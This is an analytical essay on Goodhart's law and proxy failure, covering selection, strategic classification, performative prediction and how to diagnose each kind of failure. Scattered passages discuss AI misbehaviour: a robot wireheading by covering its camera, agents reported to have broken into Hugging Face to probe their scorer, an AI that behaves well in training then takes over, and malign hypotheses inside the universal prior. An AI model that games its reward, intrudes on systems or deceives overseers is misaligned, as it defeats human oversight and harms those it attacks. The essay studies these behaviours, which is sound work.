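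In the typology, every Goodhart problem is a mistake of inference, but it also requires an intervention. A failure occurs when the target responds worse than expected and the regulator, on learning this, sees that a different intervention would have been better. By that standard, the well-informed developer has not failed, and neither has an agent that someone switches off before it reaches the forest. The definition covers even regressional failure, which Mateusz explains as an intervention that affects the measure by a route that bypasses the target. This explanation fits hiring a top scorer only if choosing the applicant counts as the intervention.

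## Does adversarial failure need an agent that can act?

An employer who only compares test scores can still hire an applicant who bought the answers. The applicant has set the score from outside, and the employer, who has not intervened, reads it as if ability had produced it. Garrabrant's example in *Goodhart Taxonomy* is aspiring professional basketball players who lie about their height. He calls adversarial failure the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, and the British firms that borrowed money just to redeposit it fit that description.

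So adversarial failure does not need an intervention by the regulator. It is less clear whether it needs one by the agent.

### An agent that only selects

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial failures into two kinds. In adversarial misalignment, an agent with its own aims knows which metric the regulator will use for selection and applies its own selection first. In cobra effects, the regulator gives the agent a reason to care about the metric.

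They relate the first family to Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald Campbell stated for social statistics. The more people use an indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the law, however, nobody has to falsify anything:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A × X

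G_R and M_R are the regulator's goal and metric, G_A and M_A are the agent's, and X is the part of M_R unrelated to G_R.

Suppose an employer hires through a recruitment agency. G_R is how well an applicant would work and X is the applicant's luck in the test, both normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The agency would earn a bonus for each hire from one half of the applicants (G_A = 1) and lose the same amount for each hire from the other half (G_A = −1). Which half an applicant is in is unrelated to ability or luck. The agency has seen the applicants' earlier work, so it knows how lucky each one was. It forwards only those for whom G_A × X is at least 1, about 16% of the pool. These are the profitable applicants who were lucky and the unprofitable ones who were unlucky. The employer then hires everyone on the list who scored at least 2.

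| Who selects | Average value to the agency | Average work quality |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Only the agency | 0 | 0 |
| Only the employer | 0 | 1.32 |
| The agency, then the employer | 0.997 | 1.00 |

The agency's list looks fair because half the people on it are profitable, the same share as in the whole pool. But the employer's cut-off removes almost everyone who was unlucky, so about 99.9% of the people hired are profitable. They are also worse workers than the employer would have found alone, because the list leaves out everyone whose luck was ordinary, and luck therefore explains more of the variation in its scores.

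Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the agent's metric need not be a useful proxy for the agent's goal before the regulator selects. They say that if X is normal, G_A and M_A are uncorrelated over the full set of states and become correlated among the states the regulator picks. This is true if X has a mean of zero and is independent of G_A, as in the example. With any other mean, G_A and M_A would be correlated from the start.

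They add that the agent could get the same effect by changing the causal structure, and doubt that the difference matters to the dynamics. But it does matter to whether the agent must intervene. The agency didn't change the applicants or their scores, yet the employer's selection served the agency. The agency still needed a channel to the employer, who would have chosen from the whole pool without the agency's list.

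### Paying for the metric

Cobra effects are named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India. In the story, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it, and India ended up with more cobras than before. Manheim and Garrabrant write the agent's new goal as its old goal plus the regulator's metric. In their "normal cobra effect", the agent then changes a cause of the metric that the regulator overlooked, such as breeding. This is metric manipulation by the agent instead of the regulator.

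In a "non-causal" cobra effect, the agent responds to the reward only by selecting. Suppose the employer pays the agency in proportion to the score of the one candidate it sends, so the agency tests 1,000 people instead of 100 and sends the top scorer. With normal noise, as in the earlier hiring example, the employer gets a better worker on average, but only 0.52 of the 1.03 extra points of score it pays for are ability. With power-law noise, the worker could be worse.

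The regulator intervenes in both kinds of cobra effect, since it sets the agent's incentive. But in the non-causal kind, nobody sets any candidate's score or ability. We can therefore describe the agency's search as pure selection or as the result of an intervention, depending on whether changing somebody's aims counts as an intervention.

AI agents may also act on the way people score them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their scorer worked.

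### Applicants who know the cut-off

Computer scientists use the term "strategic classification" for the study of agents who change their own scores. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and the Contestant, who knows the rule, may change their own features at a cost. The Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features. In one example, pupils whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. If a school admitted pupils by the number of books their parents own, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

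A Contestant changes their features only if this costs less than they gain by being accepted. Suppose applicants' abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and without coaching each applicant's score equals their ability. The employer wants applicants with an ability of at least 60. The job is worth £2,000 to an applicant, and each extra point costs £100 in coaching that teaches only test technique. An applicant will therefore pay for coaching if they need fewer than 20 extra points to be accepted.

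| Rule | Abilities of those hired | Average ability | Share below 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 60, no coaching | 60 to 100 | 80 | None |
| Cut-off of 60, with coaching | 40 to 100 | 70 | One third |
| Cut-off of 80, with coaching | 60 to 100 | 80 | None |

Before the employer announced the rule, a score of 60 meant an ability of 60. Afterwards, people who scored exactly 60 had an average ability of about 50. The applicants did all the intervening, since the employer only compared scores with a cutoff.

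Raising the cut-off to 80 corrects the employer's mistakes at the applicants' expense. Now half the people hired pay an average of £1,000 each for coaching to get jobs they would have got if coaching did not exist.

This correction works only if everyone pays the same amount per point. If half the applicants pay £50 a point and the other half £200, the first half can add at most 40 points and the second half at most 10. At a cut-off of 80, the employer hires people with abilities as low as 40 from the first half and rejects people with abilities between 60 and 70 from the second. About 22% of those hired are below 60. The right cut-off would be 100 for the first half and 70 for the second, so no single cut-off works for both.

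Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to learn a nearly optimal rule when costs are what they call separable. Roughly, each set of features has a fixed cost, and people pay only to move to a set with a higher one. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that moving between any two sets of features is then free in at least one direction. But a person with a degree and no experience and one with experience and no degree would each have to pay to become like the other. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method works in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the same game but also studies rules that are only locally optimal.

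Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network. It classified more accurately than a standard method, even when spammers gamed the classifier only a little and the researchers had partly misjudged how hard it was for spammers to change their features.

An employer could also keep the rule secret, as Garrabrant suggests for adversaries who are not superintelligent. But Hardt and colleagues argue that a rule may leak, and that outsiders can often work it out from the decisions. The employer has to keep the rule from applicants until they have taken the test, after which coaching would be too late to help them.

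### Predicting people who respond to the prediction

The regulator can suffer adversarial failure even if it only predicts. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, show this in a model where a statistician fits an equation to old data that nobody had manipulated, then publishes the equation. The people it is later applied to want high predictions, as borrowers want high credit scores, and can change the information that goes into it.

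In a simple case, the equation has one predictor with slope *b*, and changing the predictor by *a* costs a person ½*ca*². The person's best change is *b*/*c*, which raises the prediction by *b*²/*c* and costs *b*²/(2*c*). If *b* is 2 and *c* is 4, everyone adds 0.5 to the predictor at a cost of 0.5, and every prediction is too high by 1.

The statistician can correct this by subtracting 1 from every prediction. The predictions are then as accurate as they were on the old data, but people still pay 0.5 each, because anyone who stopped manipulating would get a prediction 1 too low. Hennessy and Goodhart describe this as an inefficient equilibrium in which everyone manipulates and nobody gains.

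The right correction depends on the cost function for manipulation. If the cost depends on the percentage by which people inflate the predictor, people with larger true values add more, and the statistician must reduce the slope. With an otherwise similar cost function and the same numbers, the slope falls from 2 to about 1.46. People then inflate the predictor by about 37%, which makes the predictions correct again, because 1.46 × 1.37 is about 2.

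Hennessy and Goodhart also propose a general method in which the statistician works out how people would respond to each candidate equation, adds those responses to the old data, and then checks how well the equation fits. This requires knowing people's costs, but it shows that the statistician's mistake is one of inference, even though the failure comes from other people's actions. The statistician took the average outcome among people who already had a given value of the predictor and applied it to people who would set that value themselves.

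### Rewarding improvement instead of gaming

A regulator may want people to respond to a rule by getting better. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, treat each response as an intervention by the person responding. They call it improvement if it improves the goal and gaming if it changes only the classification.

The employer's coaching could be either. Suppose each £100 lesson adds a point of ability as well as a point of score. Everyone who pays to reach 60 then has an ability of 60, and the original cut-off works perfectly. The employer cannot tell from the scores and abilities from before the rule whether coaching will teach the job or only test technique, because those data are the same in both cases.

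Miller and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. They consider a procedure that takes observational data and the effort people need to make each change, then either finds a rule that leads people to improve or correctly reports that none exists. Such a procedure could also discover the direction of causation. Suppose skilled programmers contribute more to open-source software, and either skill or contributing directly causes the other. The goal is to raise skill, and people can change their contributions without effort, but changing anything else takes too much effort to be worthwhile. Some rule would then make people more skilled if and only if contributing causes skill, so the procedure's answer would reveal which causes the other.

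Repeating this for every pair of directly linked variables gives the direction of every link. Observational data alone cannot generally determine these directions, so a procedure that reliably finds good incentives must get causal knowledge from another source. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect. Miller and colleagues add that their results are "not hardness results per se", since the regulator can learn the causal structure in other ways, such as by experiment.

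A regulator does not always have to reward only the causes of the goal. A test score does not cause skill, but if studying makes a high score easier to get, a rule based only on the score can still lead people to study. The regulator therefore has to know how people's actions would affect the goal and which actions they would choose. It needs this causal knowledge even if it never changes anyone's features itself.

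### Agents inside a hypothesis

In all these examples, the agent exists in the same world as the regulator and can at least send it a list. Garrabrant also gives an example in which the agents exist only inside the regulator's hypotheses.

It concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised method for predicting the next symbol in a sequence. The method considers every program that could print the sequence and gives a program n bits long a weight proportional to 2^(−n), so shorter programs count for more. These initial weights are called the Solomonoff prior, or universal prior. The method drops any program that gets a symbol wrong and uses the weights of the remaining programs to predict the next one. No computer can carry it out in full, because the prior is uncomputable.

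Past accuracy is the proxy here, and future accuracy is the goal. Suppose one program of 1,000 bits is always right, while another of 990 bits prints the same first million symbols and then differs. Until that point both programs fit the evidence equally well, and the shorter one has 1,024 (2^10) times the weight. If these were the only candidates, the predictor would be almost certain of the wrong symbol at the point where they first differ. The predictor has only selected among hypotheses, and if the programs differ by accident, no agent is involved.

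Garrabrant claims the difference could be deliberate, because hypotheses might predict well for a while to manipulate the world with later predictions. He sees the same pattern in an AI system that does what people want during training but stops once it has enough power to take over.

A program can contain agents if it computes a world in which they live. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that some programs would:

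- Some short programs compute whole universes. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify one that produces intelligent life.
- Some of the beings in such a universe come to control much of it and want influence over other universes too.
- They realise that their own physics, plus an instruction to read symbols from a particular place, forms a program to which the prior gives weight.
- They work out what somebody elsewhere is using the prior to predict. They write the correct symbols in that place until an important decision comes up, then write whatever would push the decision their way.

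Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then cheat without containing an instruction to cheat. It contains only the physics and the place to read from, and the beings decide to cheat after they evolve. This is Xu's reply to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that only predicts correctly.

These beings do act, but only in the world that the program computes, and they can affect the predictor's world only through its predictions. Nobody has to run the program on a real machine, because the prior assigns weights to programs by definition. Ashton's barometer also moved only inside a simulation, but a real computer ran that simulation and a real learning program pressed the button. If Christiano's argument is right, agents that never physically existed could cause the predictor to make a false prediction, though it would do harm only if somebody relied on it.

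### Whether the universal prior is malign

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers several further objections. Influencing the prior might take more computing power than it is worth, although it might be worthwhile for beings who could influence many universes at once. Groups with opposing aims might cancel out each other's influence, but a single simple universe could dominate any one decision. The beings might also be unable to reach the places that are simplest to specify, for example because those places lie at the very beginning of time. Xu answers that honest hypotheses also need complicated instructions for finding the right data, so this difficulty counts against both honest and malign hypotheses.

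Another objection, in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that beings inside a computable program cannot run an uncomputable prior or simulate anyone who does. A reply under the post says they only need to understand the prior well enough to influence it. Problems can usually be solved by several methods that need very different amounts of computing power, so the beings could use a more efficient method than the predictor does.

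Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, asks whether the prediction would be a mistake. If the evidence suggests that one is living in somebody's simulation, a good reasoner should take that possibility seriously. The predictor's odd predictions would then be reasonable, and the beings would not have exploited it. Wyeth used to reject the argument for this reason.

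He now thinks that the prior has a real flaw for them to exploit. A person who makes predictions knows that something in the world must be doing the predicting. Solomonoff induction does not build in this assumption, so it needs extra bits to explain why its data come from a thinking machine's sensors rather than from the inside of a star. A universe whose inhabitants simulate only decision-makers can explain this in fewer bits, so it may get more weight than it deserves.

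Wyeth nevertheless suspects that the prior is not malign "in practice". The hypothetical universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care about other universes. The hypothesis also becomes less probable whenever an important moment passes and nothing strange happens.

A commenter on his post also appeals to a limit on the predictor's total loss, where the loss on each prediction is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If a program of K bits would predict everything correctly, the total loss is at most about K bits, even for a computable version of the predictor that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. Another commenter objects that the limit does not prevent an agent from waiting for a moment when a false prediction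 would be useful. An error made with 99.9% confidence adds about 10 bits of loss, so a limit of 1,000 bits allows about 100 such errors.

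## Where does selection end and intervention begin?

If an employer hires the top scorer on the same test every year, schools may start teaching to that test. Each year's choice then affects the scores the employer chooses from next, even though the employer has only selected from the scores it was given.

### Trying options or living with them

The AI researcher Abram Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use the word "optimisation" for two things. In selection, one can try an option, see how good it is and discard it, and only the final choice matters. A program that tests thousands of designs and prints the best one works this way. In control, one gets a single path through the world, and every step matters. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which can't fly ten routes and keep the best. Each turn also limits the turns it can make later.

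It is easier to measure how well selection has worked than how well a missile has steered, because with selection one can compare the chosen option with a random one from the same list. The routes the missile did not take are hypothetical, so any comparison with them depends on assumptions about what would have happened.

Demski offers no exact definition and finds problems with each one he tries. One candidate is that in selection, a choice never affects how good the later options are. By that test, playing a row of slot machines with different average payouts would be selection, since pulling one lever leaves all the machines as they were. But every pull counts towards the player's winnings. If one machine returns £1 on average and another 50p, a player who tests the worse one 100 times gives up £50 on average. A program that simulated the same 100 pulls would lose nothing. Demski therefore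 counts playing the slot machines as control.

He prefers to ask whether only the final result matters or every result along the way does. Natural selection is plainly a kind of selection, but it doesn't fit this definition either, because it has no final result and every generation has to survive.

Demski also suggests that "selection" and "control" may describe two ways of analysing the same process. A chess program can't take back a move, so its play is control, but it picks each move by selection, searching through many positions that never appear on the board. If the program overrates certain positions, the search will tend to find them, and the program can't undo the move it then makes.

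### Test launches that leave debris

Manheim applied the distinction to rockets in a series of posts that includes *What does Optimization Mean, Again?* (2019). Engineers who want to send people to the moon first use equations to settle the broad design. They then simulate many rockets and flight paths, build and test a few, and launch one with a guidance system that keeps it on course. Simulation is selection, because a simulated crash costs almost nothing, while the final flight is control.

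Proxy failure can occur in a simulation, before launch. If the simulation scores flight paths by fuel use, the best-scoring path may swing around the sun and burn the astronauts. If it scores structures by low weight, the best-scoring structure may have a weakness that appears only in untested conditions. Manheim calls the first failure regressional and the second extremal. But the first seems closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because the score omits the astronauts' safety entirely rather than measuring it with noise.

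Test launches are harder to classify. The engineers mean only to compare designs, but each launch can leave debris in orbit that endangers later ones. Suppose the first design fails 30% of the time, each new design is one percentage point safer than the last, and the debris from each launch makes every later launch one point riskier. After 20 launches, the next design would fail only 10% of the time in a clean orbit, but the debris raises that to 30%, so the test results show no improvement over the first design. Manheim classifies this as causal failure because sampling the options has changed the conditions for later samples.

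He also points out that causal failure needs little optimisation pressure. Overfilling a cup is an extremal failure, which comes only from pushing too far, but moving the cup to catch more water may break it against a wall at the first attempt. In the best-of-n experiments, by contrast, a developer could limit the damage by drawing fewer answers.

The slot machine and rocket examples show that Demski's boundary differs from the one between selection and intervention. The gambler must accept the result of every pull but does not alter the machines. The engineers alter the conditions of their own tests, even though they are only comparing designs.

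### Can a controller suffer proxy failure?

Demski responded to the rocket example by tentatively suggesting that Goodhart's law applies only to selection, except perhaps in the causal case. When a process selects, one can find the score it uses and compare it with what people wanted. A simple controller may contain no score. An observer infers its goal from the result it steers towards, so there may be no separate proxy to compare with that goal. If a controller compares options inside a model, that part of it is selecting, and the law applies to that part. Causal failure might be the exception because a controller's model can be wrong about what its actions cause.

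Manheim agreed that over-optimisation works differently in the two settings, but thought the connections were worth noting. Both stressed that they were unsure. Demski then partly withdrew his suggestion, saying that the four kinds might apply to controllers after all, though in a more complicated way.

A thermostat hung just above a radiator supports the withdrawal. While the heating is off, the thermostat is as warm as the rest of the room, so its reading is a good proxy for the room's temperature. When the heating comes on, it warms the thermostat first, and the thermostat switches the heating off when it reads 20 degrees, while the far side of the room is still at 15. The thermostat does not search through options and has no model of the room. Nobody has to guess at its aims, because the goal belongs to the people in the room. The failure is causal in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, because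 the heating raises the reading by a route that bypasses most of the room.

Demski also raised the problem of wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. For example, engineers might reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera sees no dirt, and the robot might learn to cover the camera. Demski had never been comfortable assigning this to one of the four kinds. Part of the difficulty is deciding who the regulator is. The failure is causal if the regulator is the robot, because it has manipulated its own metric, but adversarial if the regulator is the engineers, because the robot is then a separate agent with different aims.

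He later added that wireheading makes sense only if the agent has partial access to the true value and cuts that connection. The camera carried information about the floor until the robot covered it. A program that picks the best of n finished answers cannot cut such a connection unless one of the answers can alter the scorer.

### Does an oracle only select?

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Manheim describes this as pure selection, since an oracle cannot directly affect anything. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, he calls oracles the only approach that avoids the causal mistakes he worries about. But he warns that if people rely on a powerful oracle, the resulting changes can become irreversible.

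The description is right for an oracle whose answers nobody uses, but people usually consult an oracle to decide what to do. Suppose a traveller asks one whether to visit the forest in Rezende and colleagues' example and hug whatever bear turns up. An oracle that answers from the record of past hugs will make the same mistake as the agent and recommend the plan. A traveller who follows that advice will do worse on average than one who stays at home. The oracle only selects an answer, but the question is about an intervention, which the traveller then carries out.

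Telling the oracle to recommend only plans with small side effects would not reliably help. Manheim argues that any estimate of a plan's impact comes from the same causal model as the plan, so a mistake in the model affects both.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An oracle's answer can also become wrong because people read it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. For instance, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

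Suppose a newspaper forecasts how many thousands of people will come to a town fair. Crowds attract crowds, so attendance averages 10 plus half the published forecast. If the paper publishes a forecast of 0, about 10 thousand people come. The paper learns from this and forecasts 10 the next year, and 15 come. It then forecasts 15, and 17.5 come. Each round of retraining halves the remaining error, and the forecasts approach 20, the only number that makes itself true:

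10 + ½ × 20 = 20.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable, because retraining on the outcomes it produces gives the same forecast. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the outcomes respond weakly enough to the predictions. In this example, attendance has to change by less than one person for each extra person in the forecast. If attendance rose by 1.2, the forecasts would start at 0, go to 10, then 22, then 36.4, and keep growing. If it fell by one because people avoid crowds, they would alternate between 0 and 10 forever.

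The forecaster does the same calculation whether or not anyone reads the result. If the paper never published its forecasts, readers would have nothing to react to, attendance would average 10 every year, and a forecast of 10 would be right. Publishing that forecast makes it too low by 5. So publication is the intervention, and its effect would not show up in a record of unpublished forecasts.

None of this is yet a Goodhart effect, because the paper has only been estimating. It becomes one if the editor tries out many forecasting rules in print and keeps the one with the smallest average squared error. Suppose larger forecasts also make the crowd less predictable, so that attendance has a standard deviation of a quarter of the forecast. A forecast of 20 is right on average, and its average squared error is 5² = 25. With a forecast of 16, attendance averages 18 with a standard deviation of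 4, so the average squared error is 2² + 4² = 20, the lowest possible value.

The editor will therefore keep a rule whose forecasts are 2,000 too low on average, because those forecasts make the crowd easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish this kind of optimum from a stable point. The rule is better for a reader who wants only a small typical error, but the organisers lose 2,000 visitors. An oracle that people select for accuracy could similarly learn to steer events through its answers alone.

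### Choosing the parents of the next generation

Breeding raises the same problem, though it involves no forecast. A breeder who picks the best hens in a flock changes none of them, but the choice determines what the next flock will be like.

In an invented example, each hen has two inherited traits. V is the number of extra eggs she lays because she is vigorous, and A is the number she gains by pushing other hens away from the food. The flock loses by this aggression, so that each hen's yearly egg count, measured from the original average, is

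V + A − 3 × (the flock's average A).

V and A are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The breeder wants a flock that lays many eggs and uses each hen's own egg count as the proxy.

The top tenth of hens lay about 24.8 eggs more than average, and vigour and aggression each contribute half. If the breeder leaves these hens where they are, they go on laying that many. If they become the parents of the next flock, and their daughters inherit both traits in full on average, the new flock's average is

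12.4 + 12.4 − 3 × 12.4 = −12.4.

The daughters of the best layers lay about 12 fewer eggs each than the original flock. If the traits keep varying as much as before, each later generation will lay about 12 fewer eggs per hen than the one before it.

By Garrabrant's test, this failure is causal. A breeder who looked for flocks that already had a high average count would find vigorous, peaceful ones. The failure comes from making a flock out of hens with high individual counts. Choosing those hens is therefore both selection among the hens alive today and an intervention on the average aggression of the next flock.

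Repeated selection also raises the sum of vigour and aggression much further than one search could. After five generations, the sum averages 124, almost nine standard deviations above its starting average. The breeder would have had to search about a billion billion of the original hens to find one at that level.

### Feedback with consequences

Manheim and Garrabrant count selection alone as enough for some kinds of failure. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, start from feedback instead. Their first example is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty for each rat's tail. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, perhaps because people had let them go to breed, and some residents set up rat farms. John and colleagues argue that a pressure towards proxy failure arises when two conditions hold:

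- The regulator gives feedback based on the proxy, and this has consequences for the agents. It may reward them or select among them.
- The system is complex enough to offer many ways of raising the proxy that are partly independent of the goal.

The pressure doesn't always lead to failure. If a company rewards staff on a metric unrelated to profit, bankruptcy may end the practice. A proxy can also inflate, as school grades have, and in some cases remain informative.

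The first condition can be met without anybody reacting as the people of Hanoi did, because John and colleagues use "agent" for anything that the regulator rewards or selects. An agent need not be conscious "or even active in any sense", as long as it can produce the proxy in more than one way. In their account of addiction, the agents are representations in the brain that compete for attention and energy. The brain uses dopamine as a proxy for value, so drugs that raise dopamine directly strengthen the representations linked to taking them, although no part of the brain has planned this. The process resembles wireheading, because the drug acts on the signal and bypasses what the signal normally tracks.

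The second condition is also broader than it sounds, because it covers actions that affect both proxy and goal, but unequally. Fertiliser has such an effect in the grain merchant's fields, even though one simple curve describes its whole effect on the yield. On that reading, "complex" means little more than that the proxy is imperfect. John and colleagues make the stronger claim that failure becomes more likely as a system becomes more complex. They reason that a regulator cannot foresee every consequence in such a system, and that raising the proxy alone often takes agents fewer resources than raising it together with the goal. They acknowledge that this claim still needs rigorous testing.

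In an appendix, they relate their account to Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of failure. They treat regressional and extremal failure as problems of inference, because an inferential procedure generally has no actuators, and causal and adversarial failure as problems of control. They consider strict inference problems that lead to no action "of minor interest". They say that once a robot acts on a faulty inference, it makes the measure a worse one.

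The breeder's choice of parents makes a hen's own egg count a worse guide to what her daughters' flock will lay. An employer who hires once has no such effect, because the relation between score and ability among the applicants stays the same. The merchant who buys the wrong field doesn't change how fertiliser affects wheat either. The employer and the merchant lose by acting on a mistaken inference, but their actions don't make the proxy any worse.

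### Rules of thumb and rival controllers

One of the 20 commentaries that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with the article compares proxies with heuristics, the rules of thumb that people use in place of difficult judgements. For example, people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This rule can mislead them when the news covers a rare event heavily, but using the rule does not make it less accurate. The commentary concludes that complexity can make both heuristics and proxies fail, but that feedback occurs only in proxy failure. It suggests that heuristics avoid feedback because memory has no aims that conflict with the decision-maker's. Rat tails might likewise have been a good enough proxy in Hanoi if the residents had wanted fewer rats as much as the officials did.

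A heuristic can still fail under selection. A person who judges how common a danger is by how easily examples come to mind may be slightly wrong about any one danger, but if they use the same rule to pick the most common of 50, they will tend to pick the one that the news exaggerates most. Memory has no aims that conflict with the person's, and the rule is no worse than before, but choosing the highest estimate has made the error larger.

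Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, defines a proxy as a signal that tells a controller about the state of its target. For Pernu, proxy failure requires more than a bad signal. The target must also actively change its own state in response to the controller, so that the two systems adapt to each other. Which of them has failed depends on the point of view. An addict may have failed by the standard of long-term goals, while the dopamine system is working as it should. Pernu thinks only the perspective of a more encompassing system can settle which one is in control.

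John and colleagues answered their critics in *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* (2024). They welcome using control theory but doubt that it removes talk of goals, as Pernu hopes, because a controller's target state is itself a goal. They also deny that the larger system always provides the right standard. For example, a market may reward companies for selling addictive products, in which case the goals that matter are arguably those of the individual buyers. They think one can speak of proxy failure only after specifying the regulator, the goal and the agent.

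The same point came up over peacocks. Another commentator, Nonacs, held that a peahen who picks a showy mate has not been misled, because her sons will be showy and find mates too. John and colleagues accept this as a valid way to define her goal, but reply that a population that did not compete over tails would waste less energy and be fitter on average, so a choice that meets the peahen's goal can still leave the population worse off.

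### What each definition gains

The table shows whether a case can qualify as proxy failure under each definition, assuming that the result is worse than the proxy suggested. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition is the broadest and requires only selection. John and colleagues require feedback with consequences, and Pernu requires a target that responds.

| Case | Selection is enough | Feedback with consequences | The target must respond |
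|---|---|---|---|
| An employer ranks applicants, then cancels the vacancy | Yes | No | No |
| An employer hires the top scorer once, from a fixed pool | Yes | Arguably | No |
| A breeder chooses parents by their egg counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Applicants buy coaching to pass a known cut-off | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The single hire is debatable under the middle definition. The employer selects by the score, and being hired is a consequence for the applicant. But John and colleagues expect feedback to drive the proxy upwards, through the agents' behaviour or something like evolution, and one hire from a fixed pool leaves no time for either. Best-of-n is similar, but John and colleagues include AI systems in which the agents are merely possible strategies, which suggests that they would count it.

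Under the broad definition, a ranking can be a failure before anybody acts on it. This definition also covers the experiments in which a reward model chose among thousands of finished answers and made a language model's arithmetic worse. Under Pernu's definition, those results would be signal failures, even though they came only from optimising a proxy.

The narrow definition distinguishes a measure that was always imperfect from one that gets worse because people use it, a difference that also matters to critics of regressional Goodhart. In practice, the two need different corrections. If an employer's test is merely noisy, the employer can work out once how far to discount high scores, and that discount will hold as long as the same sort of people apply. If applicants respond to the test, last year's discount may already be wrong, and the employer has to keep revising it, as the newspaper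 did with its forecasts. The revisions may converge, as they did when the crowd rose by half the forecast. If the response is stronger than that, each correction can cause a larger error than the one it removed.

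## How can an evaluator tell which kind of failure has occurred?

An employer whose new staff disappoint has to find out why before deciding what to change. Selection lowers the correlation between proxy and goal even when nothing else has changed, so a fall in that correlation is not enough to identify the cause.

Suppose M and G are normal with a correlation of 0.5, and the employer keeps only people who score more than two standard deviations above the mean. These are about 2.3% of applicants, and their scores lie close together, with a variance only 0.114 times that of the whole pool. If we measure both variables in standard deviations, the line that predicts G from M has a slope of 0.5. Among the people kept, the line therefore accounts for a variance in G of 0.5² × 0.114, or about 0.029. The variance around the line is still 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. The correlation is the square root of the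 line's share of the total:

√(0.029 / (0.029 + 0.75)) ≈ 0.19.

Nobody has changed a score, and selection has helped, since the people kept are on average 1.19 standard deviations better at the work than the pool. Manheim calls this kind of fall in correlation inevitable once people use a metric, for example by picking out its high values. The correlation among the people kept is often the only one an employer sees, because employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed. It is also hard to measure. Only about 23 of 1,000 applicants clear the bar, and with 23 people the standard error of the correlation is about 0.2, so the employer could not tell 0.19 from zero.

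A real failure can also leave the correlation unchanged. If coaching in test technique adds ten points to everyone's score, for example, every prediction of ability will be too high. It is better to track the average value of the goal at each score. Selecting by M doesn't change that average, so if it changes by more than chance would explain, something besides selection has happened.

### Four explanations for the same hires

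Suppose the employer has learned from a few past staff that each point of score above the average of 50 goes with half a point of ability. It therefore expects an ability of 65 from people who score 80. A year after hiring, they average 60. Each kind of failure could explain this:

- Regressional: the test is noisier than the employer thought. The noise has a variance of 200 instead of 100, so only a third of each extra point is ability.
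- Extremal: the pattern holds up to a score of 70 and then stops. Higher marks come from questions that have nothing to do with the job.
- Causal: the employer coached all the applicants in test technique, which added ten points to every score. A coached 80 is worth the same as an ordinary 70.
- Adversarial: applicants heard about the cut-off and bought the same coaching themselves.

There is a test for each explanation.

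| Kind of failure | Test | Cost | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Measure the chosen cases again, with an independent error | A second measurement of each case | The two errors share a cause |
| Extremal | Measure the goal directly at several levels of optimisation pressure, including the tail | Trying out low scorers and finding enough very high ones | Rare, very large noise causes the decline |
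| Causal | Push randomly assigned cases to a score and compare them with cases that reached it naturally | Changing real cases and waiting for results | The effect depends on how many cases one pushes |
| Adversarial | Compare behaviour before and after people know the rule, or check it against an undisclosed metric | Keeping a secret, or having records from before | Something else changes at the same time |

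Before trying anything new, the employer can retest the people who scored 80 and look at staff who scored 60, if it has any. These are the averages it would find:

| Explanation | Retest score of people who scored 80 | Ability of people who scored 60 (expected: 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | 60 | 53.3 |
| Extremal | 65 | 55 |
| Causal | 70 | 50 |
| Adversarial | 70 | 50 |

The last two rows are the same because coaching has the same effect whoever arranges it. Measuring these people further will not distinguish the two explanations, so the employer needs to know who did the coaching and what prompted it.

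### Running the tests

A retest shows how much of a high score was luck, because luck on the first test doesn't carry over to the second. If people drop from 80 to 60 on the retest and their work is also worth 60, luck explains the whole gap. If they drop only to 70 and their work is still worth 60, the remaining ten points come from something that raises their score each time but doesn't help with the job. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends using one proxy to choose and another, with an independent error, to estimate the value of what was chosen. Developers do this when they set aside some of their data to test a trained model. The second measurement stays reliable only as long as nobody uses it to choose. An employer who retests ten people and hires the one with the best retest score is again selecting partly for luck.

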